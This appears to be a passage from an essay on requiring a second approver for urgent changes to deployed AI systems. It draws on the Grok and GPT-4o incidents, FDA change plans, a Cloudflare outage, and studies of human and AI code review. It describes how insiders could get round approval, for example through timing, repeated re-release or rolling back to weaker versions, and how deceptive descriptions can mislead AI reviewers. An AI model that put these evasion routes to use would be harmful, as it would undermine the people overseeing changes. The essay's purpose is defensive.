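An author could wait until a friend is on duty, or until an hour when the approver is likely to be too tired to check the edit carefully. The unauthorized Grok edit of May 2025 took effect in the middle of the night, when few colleagues would have been watching. Software can make such timing less useful by choosing the approver from several people on duty and showing that person the exact edit, with the model's answers before and after it. Someone else can review the edit the next morning.

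Approving a fix after its release removes the wait. Suppose a harmful fix does ℓ dollars of damage per hour until someone removes it. Waiting d hours for review costs h × d, whereas releasing the fix first and reviewing it over the same period costs about p × ℓ × d. Both costs are proportional to d, so releasing first is cheaper whenever h exceeds p × ℓ. If a bad fix in the address case did $100,000 of damage per hour, p × ℓ would be $1,000 an hour, far below the leak's $100,000.

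This reasoning assumes that the fix ends the original fault, that removing a bad fix ends its harm, and that someone does the review. Removing a fix cannot undo a published address or a vote cast on false information. The company can enforce the review by having software withdraw the change unless a second person approves it within, say, 12 hours.

An insider could release the same edit again every 12 hours, or might need only one 12-hour period, such as the last evening before an election. The company should refuse a renewal without a second person's approval and immediately alert people outside the author's team. Automatic expiry can also bring back a fault by withdrawing a good fix at 4 a.m. Software should warn the staff on duty before a fix expires and, if nobody responds, fall back to a safe state, such as keeping the faulty tool switched off.

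A company could also limit what one person may change alone in an emergency, for example by letting them switch off a tool but not add a logit bias or install new weights. Forbidding new prompt text would go too far, since OpenAI's first repair of the flattering GPT-4o was an edit to the system prompt. An on-call approver could have approved that edit, though, because another ten minutes would have mattered little after two days of monitoring.

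### When a rollback needs approval

Returning to an approved version seems to be the safest change one person can make alone, because colleagues have reviewed that version and users have already tried it. Letting staff roll back without approval also makes them less reluctant to undo a mistake. Under a broad list of covered surfaces, adding sample change B, C or D would require approval, but one engineer could remove any of them.

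However, the old version may also be faulty. If a company tightened a filter because the earlier one had let people get instructions for a poison, restoring the earlier filter would restore access to those instructions. An insider could also search old versions for one with weaker safeguards or a political slant they favour, then restore it. When a company finds a serious fault in a version, it should therefore withdraw that version's approval, so that the software no longer lets anyone roll back to it without new approval.

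A partial rollback can also create something that nobody has approved. The company may have tested an old system prompt with old weights, and the same prompt may work differently with new ones. Old instructions can also return by accident, as xAI says happened to Grok in July 2025. A rollback should be exempt from approval only if it restores the whole earlier combination of weights, prompts, settings and filters. If part of that combination no longer exists, because a supplier has withdrawn a model or changed a tool, the result is a new version and needs approval.

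A version approved a year ago may also lack protection against attacks discovered since, so the company could limit rollback without new approval to versions approved in the past month. If the only safe version is older, an approver on call can weigh its known faults against those of the current version. This decision can be quick because two known versions are easier to compare than an old version and a new repair.

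### Change plans for medical devices

Another way to avoid waiting is to get changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again for each one.

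The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and a new version in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), if a change is on the plan's list and the maker follows the plan's methods and specifications exactly, the maker records the change in its quality system and needs no new submission. Otherwise, the maker must assess the change under the ordinary rules for device changes.

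In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. In its plan, the company proposes to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of tumours and wrongly marks no more than 10% of healthy scans in a fixed test. Under the plan, the company may release a version that finds 94% and wrongly marks 8%, but not one that finds 96% and wrongly marks 13%, even if it thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. The plan doesn't cover adapting the software to read heart scans, however well it performs.

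The protection depends on how narrow the plan is. The FDA's draft guidance for devices in general recommends "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical devices*. A plan that let a company "adjust the prompt to address safety concerns" would approve almost any edit in advance.

An AI company could write similar plans for emergencies it can foresee, with limits like these invented ones:

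| Urgent change | Limits approved in advance | Check before release | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a filter | The cut-off score stays between 0.5 and 0.8 | Refusals of ordinary medical questions rise by less than 2 points | Blocking a new subject |
| Switch off a tool | The tool is on a named list | The chatbot still answers without it | Replacing it with another tool |
| Replace the system prompt | The new text is one of two reviewed fallback prompts | The prompt passes a short safety suite on the current weights | Any new wording |

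Such a plan goes further than the pre-approved ranges described earlier because it also specifies the test and the result needed to pass. Software should check that each change stays within the limits, since an author who is in a hurry or has something to hide might falsely claim that it does. The company should review the plan whenever it installs new weights.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. The change plans that the FDA approves are mainly for planned improvements, and the maker still has to do all the testing even though it doesn't have to file a new application. The FDA is also independent of the maker, whereas an AI company's plan might need approval only from a colleague of the person who wrote it. That colleague should examine the plan more carefully than an ordinary edit, because one approval may permit hundreds of changes.

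### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

A standing emergency procedure can also fail in a case nobody has tried. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, reports such a failure in an outage that began with an urgent effort to protect customers.

Researchers had disclosed a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall, which looks for malicious requests, held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. To protect more customers, the company began a gradual rollout of a 1-megabyte limit. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, so they decided to switch it off.

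They made this second change through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used a killswitch, a control built to disable a misbehaving rule quickly, and followed its written procedure. But nobody had applied the killswitch to a rule that starts another set of rules. On Cloudflare's older servers, the code skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read a result that did not exist. The affected websites returned errors instead of pages.

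The outage began at 08:47 UTC and reached its full extent a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

Cloudflare released the urgent protective fix gradually, but a supporting change that looked harmless caused the outage. Cloudflare does not say whether a second engineer approved that change. Approval alone would probably have done little, because a reviewer would have needed to connect a request to switch off a test tool with an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for many years. Gradual release could have reduced the damage even if everyone missed the error. If Cloudflare had first tried the change on 1% of its servers and taken just as long to reverse it, the damage would have been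 about a hundredth as large.

Cloudflare had suffered a similar outage on 18 November, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It believed the improvements it planned after that outage would have helped in December, but it had not finished them. These included gradual release, health checks and fast rollback for configuration changes, and emergency controls that still work when other systems fail. The company halted other changes to its network while it worked on better safeguards. In a further account on 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) named this programme "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work.

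Cloudflare also planned to make its software log a bad configuration file and then either return to a known good state or let traffic through without inspection. In a chatbot, letting every answer through when a filter breaks can expose users to dangerous ones, while blocking every answer stops the service. Returning to the last approved filter avoids both problems if the company has kept a working copy.

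### Evidence on the cost of approval

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and run software and looks for statistical relationships between their organisations' practices and results. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by managers or boards outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external process was associated with fewer failed changes. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as cited in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, reports an earlier result from the same research. Organisations with external approval released software less often and took longer to deliver each change and to restore service after a failure.

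DORA explains that slow approval leads teams to batch changes into larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier. It recommends approval by a colleague during development, supported by automated tests, and accepts this as a way to ensure that no single person controls a change from start to finish. Multi-party approval as defined here can therefore follow DORA's advice, as long as the second person is close to the work. DORA also advises making the ordinary process fast enough to use in emergencies, which would leave an insider no less strict process to choose instead.

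The surveys cannot establish that external approval makes performance worse, because an organisation may create an approval board in response to a series of failures. The surveys also don't cover deliberate abuse by insiders. If an engineer secretly released sample change B and the chatbot kept running, the change would count as a success in the failure rate.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined records instead of relying only on surveys. For the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, the regulator analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. It found these rates of failure:

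| Type of change | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The low rate for emergency changes does not prove that quick approval is safe. The FCA notes that when a fix goes wrong, staff may record the problem under the incident they were already trying to solve. Staff may also take more care in an emergency. Firms labelled between 3% and 5% of changes as emergencies overall, but some labelled almost 20%. The FCA links emergency changes to old technology, though a high share could also mean that staff at some firms use the label to avoid the normal process.

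The FCA found that approval boards accepted more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. This may mean that the boards add little, or that staff withdraw weak proposals before the meeting or prepare more carefully because they expect questions. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had fewer incidents, as did firms that made smaller, more frequent releases.

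Critics of approval boards cite an outage at the Swedish bank Swedbank. *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (sysdesign-wiki, 2023) quotes the regulator's finding that none of the bank's controls "were able to capture the deviation". The deviation was from the required process, so it shows a failure of enforcement and is weak evidence about what happens when people follow the process.

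More recently, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changes when there is too much to review. It follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the main version) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

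The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The company responded largely by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
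| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares start from the same period as the volume figures, about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. This suggests that reviewers gave each change less attention, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

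People whose changes received a thorough review also waited. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to release. That figure rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review. A materiality threshold set too low could strain reviewers in the same way.

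He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes needed extra fixes. They warn that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers program code at one company with generous AI budgets, and it did not measure changes in a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it had stopped mentioning a politician.

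### Fast repair as an alternative to approval

OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-4o can support an argument for fewer approval steps. If a company can find and reverse mistakes within days, L is small, and money spent on monitoring and rollback may prevent more harm than money spent on approvers. The company would also learn from real use what its tests failed to predict.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he described OpenAI's launch process as "close to a five alarm fire". He argued that the testers whose doubts OpenAI overruled should have a veto, so that OpenAI would have to persuade them before launching. He also argued that if a model seems wrong and nobody knows why, the company should not release it.

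Both positions can be right about different changes. An ordinary launch has a low h, because users already have a working model and lose only a few days of improvement, so a veto does little harm. When a harmful model is already in use, h may be high, and a tester's veto over the repair could prolong the damage. Fast repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. Flattery was obvious to many users, but the missing name in sample change B might go unnoticed for months, and being able to roll back within minutes would not help during that time.

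An emergency exemption should therefore apply only to repairs of faults that other people can see and check. It should not cover a new feature with a tight deadline or a correction supported only by its author's word. If a lawyer demands the immediate removal of a politician's name, the company can ask a second lawyer and an on-call engineer to approve a temporary block, then review it fully the next day.

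### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

AI reviewers could almost eliminate the wait for approval. They work at night, and senior managers don't intimidate them. They have also improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a known bug. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a version built on Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. The Opus 5 reviewer took about 10 minutes and cost $2.97 per change.

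The researchers estimate that human and AI reviewers together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for humans alone. The human figure follows from the test's design, which used about equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught before release and bugs they had missed. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is a fairer measure of what AI adds.

Urgent fixes are hard for these systems to review. After adjusting for size and other differences, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the change was a bug fix. A reviewer with a 70% chance of catching a bug in other changes would have about a 55% chance in a bug fix. The researchers suggest that the AI may focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it breaks. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where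 finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

The test measured whether a known bug appeared in a list of comments. It did not measure how often an AI would block a sound change, and the best reviewer made about six comments per change. The test also did not cover system prompts or logit biases. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic later tried two AI models and only one found the fault, so the result can depend heavily on the choice of model.

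A second party should also be independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes, both will miss 9% if their errors are unrelated, but 30% if they have the same blind spots. AI reviewers seem to overlap more than humans do, at least when reviewing scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, against 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Adding a second AI may therefore help less than adding a person, especially if the same model wrote the change.

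Making an AI reviewer independent of the change's author is harder. An insider could alter the reviewer's instructions, so changes to them need another person's approval, like changes to anything else the policy covers. The insider could also lie about the change. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or code comments. A human can be fooled too, but may remember that the author asked for something similar last month, or call the lawyer who supposedly demanded the change.

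Some companies already let AI approve code. He and colleagues report that, towards the end of their study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. That may be reasonable for routine code, but it is not multi-party approval without a second person, and it loses much of the deterrent that a human colleague provides.

On the emergency path, an AI reviewer can check an urgent fix in the minutes before release and block the release if it finds a serious fault. A person then approves or withdraws the fix within a few hours. If the fix changes the model the reviewer runs on, the company should use the last approved version for the review, so that a damaged model does not review its own repair.
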